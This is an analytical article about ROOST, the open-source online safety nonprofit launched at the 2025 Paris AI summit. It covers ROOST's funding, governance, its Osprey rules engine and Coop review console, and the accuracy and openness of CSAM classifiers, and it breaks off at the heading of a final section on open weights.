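# ROOST, the open-source online safety nonprofit launched at the 2025 Paris AI summit

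## What was announced in Paris, and who stood behind it

ROOST, short for Robust Open Online Safety Tools, is a US nonprofit that builds free software for finding, reviewing and acting on harmful content. It launched on 10 February 2025 at the AI Action Summit in Paris, a two-day meeting of political leaders and technology executives. Its main products are Osprey and Coop. Osprey, a rules engine that Discord donated, checks each event on a platform against written conditions and triggers an action when the event meets them. Coop is a review console with child-abuse reporting. ROOST also runs the ROOST Model Community, a public programme for sharing, documenting and testing open safety models. Any online service may use all of these, but they are meant mainly for smaller services, which cannot afford to build their own.

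### Why every platform was building the same tools

Trust and safety is the work of finding and acting on abuse by an online service's users. Much of it relies on basic infrastructure. A service that accepts uploads needs at least a way to match images against known illegal ones and a screen where a moderator can open a reported post and decide what to do with it. These needs differ little between services, yet most companies built their own tools and kept them private. There were a few exceptions, such as PhotoDNA, Microsoft's tool for recognising child sexual abuse material (CSAM).

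Juliet Shen, ROOST's head of product, previously worked on safety products at Snap, Grindr and Google. She told the journalist Casey Newton that most of the engineers and product managers her team interviewed complained of having to build crucial tools from scratch at every company (Platformer, *An overdue idea for making the internet safer just got the funding*, 2025). Newton added that many only half finished the job before their employer moved them to something else.

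Buying the tools from a vendor carried a different risk, which ROOST's founders often illustrate with Smyte, a startup that sold trust and safety as a service. Clients such as GoFundMe and Indiegogo used it to scan their users' uploads for abuse, harassment and spam. Twitter bought Smyte in 2018 and shut off the clients' access thirty minutes after announcing the purchase. The chat platform Discord, also a client, had to build its own replacement. Its chief legal officer, Clint Smith, told Platformer that Snap, Reddit and others had already built everything Discord then needed, but all of it was proprietary. He recalled the company asking, "Why can't we have a common set of tools?"

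Open source software addresses the Smyte problem fairly directly. Anyone may read, run, change and share its code, so a platform can run a copy on its own servers, and no later owner can switch that copy off. The platform's data also stays on those servers.

The term "open source" needs more care with AI models. Classifiers, models that sort content into categories such as allowed and forbidden, do much of the detection work. A developer can publish a classifier's trained parameters for download while keeping the training data private. Such a model is usually called open-weights. Mistral's Shieldstral, which joined the Model Community in 2026, is an example. A platform that downloads an open-weights model has the same protection against a sudden shut-off as it has with open source code, but it cannot examine the training examples to find out, for instance, whether they included much slang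 or Swahili.

Supporters cite cybersecurity as the precedent. Companies wrote their own defences in the 1980s and early 1990s, then came to share tools such as Snort, which detects network intrusions, and OpenSSL, which encrypts data in transit. The analogy is a good one, partly because it includes the failures. Fatima Faisal Khan (2025), in *ROOST Reminds Us Why Open Source Tools Matter*, backed the project but pointed to log4j, a widely used component whose security hole showed that free code still needs maintenance and how much can depend on a few maintainers.

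Abusers can study the code of open-source safety tools to learn how to evade them, a worry that encryption libraries do not raise. ROOST's chief operating officer, Anne Bertucio, replied on its behalf in *Open by Design* that the tools provide infrastructure for detecting, labelling and routing content, while each platform keeps its own signals and decision logic private. That answer is fair for a rules engine or a review console, but weaker for a classifier with public weights, because abusers can privately test ways to evade it.

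### Online safety and frontier AI safety

Governments at the two earlier summits in the series, held at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023 and in Seoul in 2024, mainly discussed frontier AI safety. This means preventing severe harm from the most capable AI models, such as help with making a biological weapon or a system that its operators can no longer control. ROOST works instead on online safety, which means protecting people from abuse on online services, including abuse made or spread with AI. The problems it covers include an adult grooming a child in a game's chat and a synthetic image of child abuse.

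The launch publicity blurred the distinction between online safety and AI safety. ROOST's press release included the phrase "scalable solutions to promote AI safety", and Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, announced "open source AI safety for everyone". The two fields do overlap in some areas. Developers need to keep CSAM out of their training data, and Common Crawl, which supplies web data for training models, joined ROOST as a launch partner. Safety classifiers can also screen chatbot prompts and responses. But none of ROOST's promises in Paris involved testing powerful models for dangerous abilities or restraining them.

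Mozilla recalled in *ROOST*, a post from the week of the summit, that governments and large AI laboratories at Bletchley had focused on "so-called existential risks" and proposed limits on open source AI. Mozilla opposed such limits. Before the Bletchley meeting, it published an open letter with Camille François, a Columbia University professor who is now ROOST's president, arguing that openness makes AI safer. More than 1,800 people signed it. A series of workshops, the Columbia Convenings, followed. The second, an official preparatory event for Paris, brought together over 45 experts and builders and helped shape ROOST's priorities.

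ROOST grew out of one camp in an argument about open models, and Mozilla treated its launch as a sign that this camp was winning. That inference is shaky because publishing a moderation console is very different from publishing the weights of a highly capable model, and someone who fears the second can still welcome the first.

### The promises of 10 February 2025

ROOST set out its offer in ROOST's *Leading Technology Companies and Foundations Back New Initiative to Provide Free, Open-Source* (2025), the press release for the launch. It contains three commitments specific enough to check:

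1. Free, open-source tools to detect, review and report CSAM. In the United States such reports go to the CyberTipline of the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC). The promise is good if a small platform can get from a suspicious upload to a finished report without paying for software.
2. Large language models put to work "to power safety infrastructure". The wording is loose. A reasonable reading is a model that platforms can obtain and apply to their own content, with evidence of how often it gets the answer right.
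3. Core safety technologies that are easier to get and easier to use, with technical teams giving hands-on help. Here the thing to look for is adoption, particularly by organisations that did not help to found ROOST.

The release set no delivery dates, no target for the number of adopters and no standard of accuracy, so its promises are easier to keep than they may sound. Newton's report gave more detail. According to the report, ROOST would work on classifiers for several media, starting from a model for detecting abuse in audio clips that Roblox, the children's gaming platform, had already published. It would also build consoles with features to ease the mental strain on moderators. The report added that the partners had agreed to use the tools themselves and to contribute code back, a commitment that is not in the press release.

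ROOST would not write content rules itself. Each platform would still set its own policy, meaning its written rules on what users may post or do. This was prudent at a time when content moderation was under political attack in the United States, but it also means that a platform with careless rules can use ROOST's free software to enforce them.

### The money and the partners

By the launch, ROOST had raised more than $27 million for its first four years. *Launching ROOST*, a letter of thanks that Camille François published shortly afterwards, put the initial funding at $28 million, which is consistent with that figure. Either amount works out at roughly $7 million a year. Both figures are for money raised, not money spent, and ROOST did not give each donor's share in either document.

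The corporate founding partners are Discord, Google, OpenAI and Roblox. The philanthropic partners are former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, the John S. and James L. Knight Foundation, the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, AI Collaborative and the Project Liberty Institute. François said ROOST "is not a corporate membership organization" and described the foundations as joining forces against a market failure.

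Columbia's Institute of Global Politics had incubated the project, and a small seed grant from Mozilla had supported the early research. Members of Schmidt's staff then helped turn that research into a nonprofit within a few months. Launch partners included Bluesky, Wikimedia, Hugging Face, Microsoft and the Center for Democracy and Technology. Cinder also signed up, although it sells safety software and might have seen a free rival as a threat.

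Newton noted that Meta, Reddit and Snap were among the companies that had stayed away. Khan thought their absence could keep ROOST from setting standards for the whole field, though she expected holdouts to reconsider if early adopters saved money or effort. ROOST's home page in 2026 lists none of the three as partners. Their absence matters more for the standards than for the code, since companies can share and use open source software without being partners. For example, Coop's first version already connected to Hasher-Matcher-Actioner, a tool Meta had released on its own for finding copies of forbidden posts.

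### Who governs ROOST

Discord's Clint Smith chaired the board at the launch, with Eli Sugarman as vice-chair. Neither is among the seven directors in François's December 2025 announcement, *ROOST Welcomes Inaugural Board of Directors to Guide Mission and Long-Term Governance*, which names no new chair. One of the seven, Vincent Courson, works for Google, and another, Mark Surman, is president of Mozilla, an early donor. The others include Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister; Angela Lungati, who runs the open-source nonprofit Ushahidi; and Jamil Jaffer, a partner at a venture firm that invests in trust and safety businesses. In 2026 ROOST added three directors, including Maria Ressa, the Nobel Peace Prize laureate who heads the Philippine news site Rappler and teaches at Columbia. On paper, the founding companies have moved away from the top of ROOST, from a Discord executive as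 chair in February 2025 to one Google employee on the board ten months later.

ROOST's board appoints a Technical Design Committee, which guides the software's direction and steps in when contributors cannot agree. Juliet Shen's *Introducing ROOST's Roadmap & Inaugural Technical Design Committee* gives the number of members as seven but lists eight. Members serve 18-month terms. Naren Koneru, head of safety engineering at Roblox, co-chairs the committee with Vinay Rao, ROOST's chief technology officer, who previously ran safeguards at the AI company Anthropic. Other members include Sam Toizer, who leads safety products at OpenAI, and Shu Lei, who has spent ten years on safety systems for Google's advertising business and YouTube. Bluesky, GitHub and Thorn, a child-safety nonprofit, each have an employee on the committee.

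Under ROOST's *Project Roles*, people take part as individuals, and an employer does not count as a contributor merely because its staff write code. François departed from that principle in her launch letter when she announced that Roblox itself would co-chair the technical committee. ROOST introduced the members by name many months later.

### Funders who are also suppliers

The launch drew hostility as well as praise. Timnit Gebru, an AI researcher and prominent critic of the large AI companies, responded, "Satire is dead. Truly." A blogger quoted her the next day in *Roost Must Prove Itself Good. That's a Reasonable Request* and explained the objection. Google had recently dismissed about half the staff of Jigsaw, its own unit for online safety tools, and Roblox faced a lawsuit over the exploitation of children. The blogger argued that companies with these records could use ROOST to launder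 their reputations and to excuse failures they had ample money to fix in-house. The blogger also asked whether the same funds would do more good paying human moderators or supporting communities small enough to manage without such tools.

Part of this complaint has since become easier to document. Engadget's *Roblox, Discord, OpenAI and Google found new child safety group* noted at the launch that the partner companies would provide both money and technical expertise, and all four have now supplied products or services. Discord contributed Osprey. OpenAI worked with ROOST on gpt-oss-safeguard, an open model that applies a platform's own policy, and Roblox has brought several safety models into the Model Community. Coop connects to Google's Content Safety API, a service for detecting CSAM.

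ROOST defends itself by pointing to its openness. Its staff and contributors discuss designs, priorities and disagreements in public documents, issue trackers and meetings, as Bertucio described, and anyone can comment on the roadmap. ROOST keeps final administrative control of the code repositories, but anyone who dislikes its decisions may copy the code and develop it separately, which is called forking. Because platforms write their own policies, a funder also has no obvious way to impose its views on what people may post. Project Liberty, a founding partner, made the same point in *Introducing ROOST, a suite of open source tools to advance online safety*.

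The last argument is the strongest, and it removes the fear that Google or OpenAI might quietly set speech rules for other people's websites. The right to fork is less useful than it looks to the organisations ROOST most wants to help, because a volunteer-run forum cannot maintain its own version of a rules engine the way a company with fifty engineers can. Public discussion also doesn't settle who decides which tools come first, and the funders' employees have a formal say in that decision. ROOST's published plans show no sign that they have abused it. The catalogue has also spread well beyond the funders. ROOST bought the technology behind Coop from Cove, which was not a founding partner, and the Model Community includes models from Mistral, Zentropi and Musubi.

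A more telling case came in November 2026, when OpenAI produced a classifier to recognise new CSAM, images that no database yet contains, and connected it to Coop. Practitioners had repeatedly asked ROOST for an openly licensed classifier for this purpose. Shen had acknowledged the requests but left it off the list of things that ROOST would build itself. François (2025) had also conceded, in *ROOST in Review*, that some of the most urgently needed open components for child safety remained unavailable. According to ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026), OpenAI's classifier is free to organisations that apply and are approved, and applicants must have a way to review flagged material and report it to NCMEC.

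The material involved is a good reason to restrict such a tool, and other free classifiers for new CSAM carry similar conditions. But software that a company gives only to approved applicants is not open source in ROOST's own sense of the term. A platform that relies on it needs the supplier's continued consent, which is a milder version of the position Smyte's customers were in.

Independent testing would do more than governance charts to settle the charge of capture. Six days before the OpenAI announcement, ROOST launched research into the accuracy of CSAM detection tools. The research is led by Rebecca Portnoff, a member of the technical committee who was head of data science and AI at Thorn when Shen introduced her. If it covers the classifier made by OpenAI, a founding partner, and ROOST publishes an unflattering result, the charge will lose most of its force.

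### ROOST among the summit's results

Accounts differ on how closely the launch was tied to the summit. The news agency AFP, in a report that ran as Free Malaysia Today's *Tech players announce launch of safety tools for AI*, placed it "on the sidelines". ROOST, in its press release, counted it among the summit's major announcements, and François thanked President Emmanuel Macron for making it "a key outcome". Both descriptions are defensible. ROOST was a private venture that had no government among its founding partners and needed no government's signature, but the French hosts gave it a place at the summit. The hosts were not disinterested, because Martin Tisné, whom François thanked as one of the summit's envoys, also led AI Collaborative, one of ROOST's founding partners.

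About sixty countries signed the summit's declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and the United Kingdom refused. The British government complained that the text did too little on national security and global governance. The summit's largest new philanthropic venture was Current AI, a foundation for AI in the public interest, which started with $400 million, about fifteen times ROOST's budget.

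The main item on frontier AI safety was a deadline set in Seoul, where sixteen companies had promised to publish frameworks for handling severe risks from their most capable models by the time of the Paris meeting. Several did so in early February 2025, including Meta and Microsoft, but the leaders' declaration added no comparable commitment. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called the summit a missed opportunity and wanted the next one to deal with the security risks of advanced AI and the speed of its progress. ROOST's promises in Paris did not address his complaint, because none of them concerned those risks.

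## Osprey, the rules engine donated by Discord

Discord built Osprey to automatically check events on its platform, such as logins, messages and display name changes. Thousands of these events happen every second, far more than any team of moderators could look at.

### From a login attempt to a rejection

In *Osprey*, Discord's technical account of the release, Miller and Ayu illustrate the system with an imaginary user, Daffy Duck, who tries to log in. Discord's server sends Osprey a record in JSON, a common text format with named fields. The record contains the event type, "user_login_attempted", and the user's ID number, username, email address and IP address.

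Osprey first extracts the values that the rules need, which Discord calls features. Here the features are the ID number and the email address. The ID number is also an entity, Discord's word for something that persists from one event to the next and can therefore carry a label. A rule then compares the email address with a known spammer's address. Because they match, Osprey attaches the label "spammer" to the account and returns the verdict "reject" to the program that sent the event, which can then refuse the login.

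Osprey's verdict is useful only if the platform is waiting for it. The platform holds a login attempt until Osprey replies, but it can queue an event that needs no immediate answer and carry on. Osprey can apply a label in either case. Later rules can read that label, so one match may affect how the platform treats everything the account does afterwards, and a wrong label can do more damage than a single wrong rejection.

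### Rules and the models they call

Safety staff write the rules in SML, short for "Some Made-up Language". Discord modelled it on Python, a popular programming language, and kept the syntax simple enough for people with little technical training. In *How Bluesky Transformed their Safety Operations with Osprey*, a case study published by ROOST, Chang calls it "SQL-inspired", after the standard language for querying databases. The descriptions probably differ because analysts also use SML to search past events. Osprey can check rules for errors before they run, and a platform can add its own checks, such as requiring every variable name to begin with a capital letter.

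SML is deliberately limited, so engineers extend it with user-defined functions written in Python. In Discord's example, a function calls a separate model that detects spam links and returns a score between 0 and 1. A rule could then label an account if, for example, its links score above 0.9 and the account is less than a day old. According to the developer guide for AT Protocol, the open protocol Bluesky runs on, Osprey can use language models and other classifiers in the same way if they have a web address it can call.

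Osprey combines facts and scores from other systems using conditions that the platform's staff have written. It has no built-in way to interpret what a message means, so its decisions can be no better than those inputs and conditions.

### Searching past events

Osprey also keeps a searchable history of its results. In the standard setup, it sends each result through Kafka, software that carries streams of records between programs, to Druid, a database built for fast searches of very large event logs. Analysts query Druid from an investigation screen with charts, ranked tables and a live list of events. They can also open a page showing the labels and recent activity for a single user or IP address.

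ROOST's community manager and chief operating officer, Blaede and Bertucio, demonstrated the screen in *Stop Reinventing in Isolation* at FOSDEM, an open-source conference in Brussels, on 1 February 2026. They searched for events that had matched a rule on suspicious display names. A chart showed when the matches occurred, and the list beneath it included names such as "free giveaway" and "click here". An analyst could then give an account a narrower label, such as one for cryptocurrency scams, and give the label an expiry date. If many of the accounts shared an IP address, the analyst could search for that address to find the rest of the group, then write a new rule to catch those accounts.

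This makes Osprey a detailed record of what users do. Self-hosting keeps the record away from outside vendors but doesn't stop a platform's own staff from browsing it. Discord logs what its employees do in Osprey and requires them to justify access to certain events and users. Other platforms that adopt Osprey need similar controls.

### How Discord's internal tool became public

ROOST (2025) announced Osprey on 21 July 2025, together with Coop, and released a first version in October. Between the announcement and the release, five engineers spent months removing Osprey's dependencies on Discord's internal libraries one by one, while the system continued to protect the live service. They added open-source alternatives to proprietary components, such as Kafka alongside Google's Pub/Sub message queue. They also turned the rules, functions and outputs into plug-ins, so that Discord could attach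 its private ones to the same core that everyone else would use.

Discord did not release its full set of rules, most of its functions or some of its outputs, including the one that copies every result to Google's BigQuery data warehouse. Keeping the rules private makes sense, since spammers would read them. The lack of Discord's counter service, which is tied to its internal databases, is more of a handicap. Bertucio's example of a fraud signal was an IP address that had created ten other accounts within a set time, and a rule like that needs a counter. Miller and Ayu listed open counter and label services as future work. Version 1.0 included a labelling service, but the list of components that ROOST (2026) posted on the technology forum Hacker News does not include a counter.

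Discord's *How ROOST is Advancing Online Safety* says the public release of Osprey "isn't a stripped-down version". (Its author wrote as ROOST's board chair in about March 2026, so Discord evidently still held the chair after the December list of directors.) The claim is fair for the engine, because Discord now runs the open version itself. But a new adopter gets the engine without Discord's rules or most of the functions that make it effective there, and must write its own.

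Version 1.0 came out in early 2026 under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence. Discord also promised in its post that safety teams could deploy rules "without any engineering dependencies". But ROOST conceded in its May 2026 roadmap that changing a rule in version 1.0 meant editing files on GitHub and submitting a pull request, a proposed code change that someone must approve. ROOST's team shadowed analysts at Discord and Bluesky, who found this slow. Osprey can send an approved rule to its running servers within minutes, so most of the delay comes before approval.

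Version 1.1.0 was released by late July 2026. In *Osprey 1.1.0*, Shen describes new pages that list every loaded rule and every available feature, which investigators previously had to look up in the source code. The release also records each rule evaluation for later audit and measures the delay between an event's arrival and its rule firing. Platforms can connect a language model, a first step toward searching in plain English. An experimental function limits a rule to one group of users, so a team can try it on a few accounts first.

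Shen did not list a "shadow mode", in which a new rule would run on live traffic without affecting anyone, although ROOST had included one in its 2026 plans. Teams can approximate it by writing a rule with no effects attached and searching for the events it matched. That takes discipline, and a built-in mode would be safer for software that can lock people out of their accounts.

Nineteen people contributed to version 1.1.0, ten of them for the first time, which is a healthy sign for an open-source project. But as of May 2026 ROOST had not yet hired any full-time engineers for its development team, so much of the maintenance depended on volunteers and employees of companies that use the software.

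### Traffic at Discord and Bluesky

In December 2025, Discord was running about 400 million events a day through the open version, using 99 custom functions and 2,288 rules that covered 204 types of event. Miller and Ayu say each event "triggered" about 500 rules on average. They must mean that Osprey evaluated those rules, not that the rules detected abuse, because they also describe the events as mostly benign. InfoQ's *Discord Open Sources Osprey Safety Rules Engine* (2026) converts the figures into 2.3 million rules per second.

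Bluesky is the more informative case because it did not write the software. Its user base grew from about 15 million in November 2024 to about 39 million in September 2025. Its existing rules engine, AutoMod, had no visual interface, and analysts who spotted a new pattern of abuse had to ask an engineer to write the rule in the Go programming language. They investigated in separate commercial tools, where they could not search directly for a suspicious IP address.

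To install Osprey, Bluesky's engineers connected it to the network's public stream of posts and other activity. They wrote functions for Bluesky's own moderation actions and built a receiver that passes Osprey's decisions to Ozone, the company's moderation console. Chang reports that the system then handled over 45 million events a day, with peaks above 5,900 a second, and produced over 100,000 enforcement actions a day. The safety team wrote 22 rules a month, up from 13. It also expected to cut data storage costs by about 70 per cent, saving about $70,000 a year.

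ROOST's own posts give inconsistent totals for daily events. *Introducing Osprey V1.0* reports over 50 million events a day at platforms "like Bluesky", which fits Bluesky after a little growth. Shen later applied the same number to Bluesky and Discord together, although Discord alone handles about eight times as many. In her roadmap announcement of late 2025, she made the opposite error and credited "organizations like Bluesky" with hundreds of millions, which fits Discord, or the two platforms combined, as in the Hacker News post.

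### Bluesky's T-shirt rule

Accounts advertising T-shirts had bothered Bluesky long before it adopted Osprey, and a rule against them was among the first the team wanted. The rule is about 20 lines long. Chang says it labels an account as a spammer if the account is new, comes from a country on Bluesky's high-risk list, and uses a web domain known for spam. The country list is a shared variable that any rule can use, so staff need to update it in only one place.

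Many honest people have new accounts or live in the listed countries. The domain is much stronger evidence, but an established user might link to it to warn others. Requiring all three conditions catches fewer innocent people but lets some spammers through. The rule misses sellers who appear to be posting from an unlisted country, and it misses those who register a new domain until an analyst adds it.

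The country condition also means that two newcomers who post the same link can be treated differently because of where they seem to live, a drawback the case study does not discuss. That may be defensible if most of the spam comes from a few places, but Bluesky would need to check how many legitimate users the rule has labelled. Chang does not say how many accounts it has labelled, rightly or wrongly.

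### Accuracy and effect on abuse

None of the published evidence shows how many of Osprey's actions were correct or whether users now encounter less abuse. Discord, Bluesky and ROOST have supplied figures only on volume, speed and cost. None of the three is a disinterested source, because Discord donated the tool, ROOST distributes it, and the engineer who leads Bluesky's safety engineering sits on ROOST's technical committee.

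At 100,000 enforcement actions a day, a 1% error rate would mean that Bluesky made about 1,000 mistakes daily. The real rate could be far lower or far higher. Chang takes the rise in new rules as a sign of a more flexible and proactive team, but it could also have happened because Bluesky was moving its old rules across and its user base had more than doubled in a year, which gave the team more to write rules about.

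Still, the evidence shows that Bluesky, a company other than Discord, installed Osprey, ran it on a large public network without stability problems and preferred it to what it had before. Many donated corporate tools never get that far. To show that people are safer, Bluesky could publish the results of checking a random sample of actions, the share of appeals that succeed, and an estimate of how much spam users saw before and after the change. Osprey's audit logs should make at least the sample check fairly easy.

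### Smaller platforms and Matrix

In the July 2025 announcement, ROOST described Osprey as "lightweight" and especially valuable to platforms from grassroots communities upwards. But ROOST staff member Blaede (2026) later advised in *ROOST at FOSDEM 2026*, a written version of the FOSDEM discussion, that Osprey "could be overkill" for a platform with few events, which might do better to start with Coop. Osprey will run on a laptop for testing, but Druid needs substantial computing power in regular use. Discord, Bluesky and the Matrix.org Foundation run Osprey on Kubernetes, which manages software across many machines and usually requires specialist staff.

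Osprey now requires less infrastructure. A platform can send events to it directly, without Kafka, and the load-balancing component is optional. Osprey can also store its results in PostgreSQL, which many small teams already use, instead of Druid. A competent engineer at a mid-sized forum could probably get this simpler version working. It is less clear whether anyone there would have time to write and maintain the rules, and neither ROOST nor any adopter has published an account of a small platform doing so.

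ROOST's website still named only Bluesky, Discord and Matrix as users in October 2026. Matrix is an open protocol for chat across independently run servers, and its foundation operates one of them, matrix.org. ROOST prematurely called Matrix an "active Osprey user" in its announcement of version 1.0. The foundation's slides for FOSDEM listed Osprey among tools it still planned to explore, and Blaede and Bertucio said it was running only in a test environment. The project had progressed by 21 October 2026. In the summary of their Matrix conference talk, *Building a safer network, together*, Mackenzie and Shen (2026) promised to explain how matrix.org was using both Osprey and Coop, and how the foundation was making them easier for other Matrix servers to adopt. The summary has no figures, so it is unclear how much of matrix.org's traffic Osprey checks.

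Developers in the fediverse, a network of thousands of independent sites that includes Mastodon, are at an earlier stage. According to *T&S Across the Fediverse* (Blaede, 2026), several platforms plan to connect to ROOST's tools, starting with Coop. Blaede acknowledged that a server run for one person or a family could hardly operate a full set of safety software. Under the proposed solution, a few trusted providers would run the tools and small servers would subscribe. Volunteers would not have to maintain Osprey, but they would take on some of the dependence that hurt Smyte's clients.

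## Coop, the review console with child-abuse reporting

Moderators use Coop to review individual posts. It gathers reported and suspicious items into queues, shows them to moderators and sends their decisions back to the platform. Osprey looks for patterns across many events, usually without anyone reviewing the individual posts. ROOST intends the two programs to work together, but they still ran separately when Coop 1.0 came out in June 2026, so a moderator in Coop could not see what Osprey had flagged.

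### One image, from upload to report

Suppose someone posts a photograph in a chat app that uses Coop. According to ROOST's *Meet Coop V.0*, the app's server sends Coop the photograph with details of the account and the context, either for every upload or when another user reports the picture.

Coop then collects scores from the detection tools the platform has connected. One tool might compare the photograph with known abuse images, while another estimates how likely it is to be a previously unknown one. The platform's staff write rules that set thresholds for these scores. Under those rules, Coop either acts automatically or places the photograph in a queue, and a high child-abuse score can put it in the queue that moderators clear first.

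The moderator who opens the case sees the photograph beside the uploader's history, the scores and any related reports. Coop can show images in grey with an adjustable blur, and it mutes videos by default. The platform chooses the basic settings, and each moderator can adjust them. These settings reduce the moderator's exposure, but the moderator still has to see enough of the picture to judge it.

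Coop relies on the platform's own software to remove a photograph or ban an account. It sends the platform a message identifying the photograph, the action and the policy behind it. A developer has to connect Coop to the platform's software for each type of action. If the connection for removals breaks, the photograph stays up even though a moderator has decided to remove it.

For CSAM, the moderator also files a report to the CyberTipline from inside Coop, using credentials the platform gets by registering with NCMEC. Since version 1.0, these reports have automatically included IP address data, according to ROOST's *Coop 1.0*. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind*, a guide for developers, advises platforms to include as much information as possible because this helps route the report to the right jurisdiction and identify the suspect.

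### Known images and new ones

The older detection method, hash matching, reduces an image to a short string of digits called a perceptual hash, which barely changes if the image is resized or compressed. Software compares the hash with a list of hashes from confirmed abuse images and reports a match if two are close enough. Meta's PDQ, for example, produces a 256-bit hash for each image, and two images match if only a few bits differ. Because the list contains only hashes, a platform can search for known CSAM without storing any.

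A platform needs both the matching software and a list, and some suppliers offer only one. Coop connects to Meta's Hasher-Matcher-Actioner for the software, and the platform applies to NCMEC or another body for access to a list. The same mechanism can find terrorist material, intimate images posted without consent, or anything else a platform has put on its own list.

A match is strong evidence because someone has already checked the original. But hash matching cannot find new photographs or newly generated synthetic images, and a new photograph may show a child who is still in danger. To find these images, a platform needs a classifier, which estimates from the picture itself whether it shows abuse.

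*Why AI 'Model Cards' Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* (François, Mitchell and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways to build a CSAM classifier. A developer can train a model on confirmed CSAM, which requires legal access to it, or combine a nudity detector with a model that estimates age. The second method avoids training on illegal material but misses abuse in which the child's face is out of view or the nudity is not explicit. A safety engineer choosing between products typically cannot find out which method a vendor uses.

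Coop also supports OpenAI's general Moderation API, which has a category for sexual content involving minors. That category covers only text, and OpenAI tells developers not to send the API suspected CSAM. A platform that connects only this service may get help with grooming messages, but it has no automatic detection of abuse images.

### From Cove to Coop

Coop began as Cove, a moderation product that a startup of the same name hosted for clients including the workplace software company Notion. ROOST bought the technology in July 2025 with philanthropic funding. Unlike Twitter's purchase of Smyte, the deal eventually gave clients an open-source version that no owner could withdraw, and Notion kept using the product.

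ROOST could not simply publish Cove's code, because it depended on Amazon's cloud services and on Snowflake, a commercial data warehouse, and its database was designed to serve many customers from one system. ROOST spent months replacing these parts so that a single organisation could run Coop on its own machines. It also had to write proper documentation, since Cove's was minimal and meant for insiders.

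Version 0 came out in February 2026 and version 1.0 on 9 June. Version 1.0 simplified installation and added a settings page for options that had required direct access to the database. On that page, administrators can set permissions for each role or require moderators to choose a policy reason before they act.

On 9 November 2026 the Digital Public Goods Alliance added Coop to its registry, where governments, UN agencies and funders look for open technology to adopt. The registry has more than 250 entries, including Wikipedia. ROOST's *Coop is now a Digital Public Good* (2026) says that the alliance reviewed Coop against nine indicators, including licensing, ownership, documentation, privacy, platform independence and design that avoids harm.

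The listing helps a public body judge whether it can legally adopt the code and avoid dependence on one supplier. It does not show whether moderators using Coop make good decisions or whether the connected detection tools are accurate. Those tools include closed services from Google and OpenAI, which are not public goods even though Coop can call them.

### Adoption and cost

Kyodo, a messaging app with a small team, is Coop's best-documented user. According to ROOST's *Coop for Kyodo* (2026), Kyodo pays $260 a month to run Coop for six reviewers, 60% less than the alternatives. ROOST does not name the alternatives, but the figures imply that they cost about $650 a month. The $260 covers servers and related services, but not the reviewers' time or the engineering work.

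Kyodo's old system had no queues and could group reports only by user, and its backlog kept growing. With Coop, the team handled roughly 5,600 cases in one week, 99 of them automatically through matches with known chatbots, and sent 19 reports to NCMEC in under two weeks. Staff had previously filed each report by hand, a procedure Kyodo's chief executive called "absolutely horrible".

ROOST presents the 19 cases as threats that Kyodo would otherwise have missed. Some may have been, but Kyodo was already reporting to NCMEC before it adopted Coop, and ROOST doesn't give an earlier figure for comparison or explain how Kyodo found the 19. The only detection service in ROOST's diagram of Kyodo's system is OpenAI's Moderation API, which cannot identify CSAM in images, so users' reports or suspicious text may have led reviewers to many of the cases. There is better evidence that Coop lets a small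 team sort its cases and file reports much faster.

Kyodo also needed a lot of help. The documentation was incomplete when Kyodo started, and people in ROOST's community helped Kyodo's developers read logs, fix errors and reduce storage. ROOST arranged a working session with NCMEC to improve the quality of Kyodo's reports. ROOST had promised this kind of hands-on support in Paris, but it would be hard to give hundreds of small platforms the same attention.

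In June, ROOST reported that an adopter it has not named, with tens of millions of users, estimated a saving of about 95% in its annual "safety tooling costs". By November, ROOST was describing a cut of about 95% in "the safety team's costs", which is a much bigger claim if it includes wages. The June wording is more believable, because a company that replaces an expensive subscription with free software could plausibly save that much on tools but would still have to pay its moderators.

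ROOST is the public source for all these figures. Its home page names no user of Coop. ROOST mentions Notion's use of Coop in thanking the company, but gives no figures. Bluesky's published account of its safety work covers Osprey and Bluesky's own console. ROOST also lists newsrooms, fan communities and nonprofits among Coop's users, but it cannot count every user because anyone can install Coop without telling ROOST. For comparison, Thorn, another nonprofit, reports in *2025 Impact* that 86 technology companies use its CSAM detection products.

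### OpenAI's classifier for new images

Coop could already call a free classifier for new CSAM before November 2026. Google's Content Safety API has been available through it since version 0, subject to Google's approval. The practitioners who had been asking ROOST for an openly licensed classifier therefore wanted a model they could run and examine themselves, not just a free service.

The classifier that OpenAI released on 16 November does not meet that request. Approved organisations send images to OpenAI through its API and get scores back, but they don't receive the model's weights, which stay on OpenAI's servers. Coop users do gain a second free option, which gives a separate signal for images that may be AI-generated.

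OpenAI also published test results, which is unusual in this field. NCMEC helped OpenAI train and evaluate the model on restricted data from past cases. OpenAI (2026) describes the work in a model card, a document on how a model was built, what it is for and where it fails. ROOST had long campaigned for such documents and calls this the first for any CSAM classifier.

In OpenAI's evaluation on user-uploaded images, the new classifier flagged an estimated 48% fewer images than the company's existing tool while finding about the same amount of abuse, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026). At fal, a company that hosts image-generating models, reviewers confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as new CSAM. Another early tester, invideo AI, banned the user in one in four flagged cases.

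Another platform should not expect the same percentages, because CSAM is very rare in most traffic. Thorn reports that its customers processed 415.3 billion files in 2025 and found about 5.3 million suspected CSAM files, or roughly 13 per million. If a classifier catches 90% of abuse images and wrongly flags one harmless image in a thousand, almost all its flags will be correct in a test set where half the images show abuse. In a million files like those of Thorn's customers, the same classifier would find about 12 abuse images and wrongly flag about 1,000 harmless ones. A platform can raise the threshold to reduce false alarms, but it will then miss more abuse.

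The model card also revealed a serious weakness in the classifier. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) report in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* that the main detection signal caught about 61.3% of the abuse images tagged as showing Black children, against 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups. The classifier was therefore two and a half to four times as likely to miss an abuse image with the "Black" tag. It was also weaker on images of the youngest children, and OpenAI has not yet tested it on video.

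Two of the article's five authors, François and Shen, work for ROOST, which helped OpenAI distribute the classifier. They and their co-authors praise OpenAI for disclosing the gap and call on it to investigate the causes and show improvement. They point out that nobody can tell whether rival classifiers do better, because their makers publish no comparable results. That is a fair defence of the disclosure, but it doesn't help platforms that have to use the classifier now. Those platforms should keep relying on user reports and human review too, and not treat a low score as proof that an image is harmless.

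### Should the weights be open?

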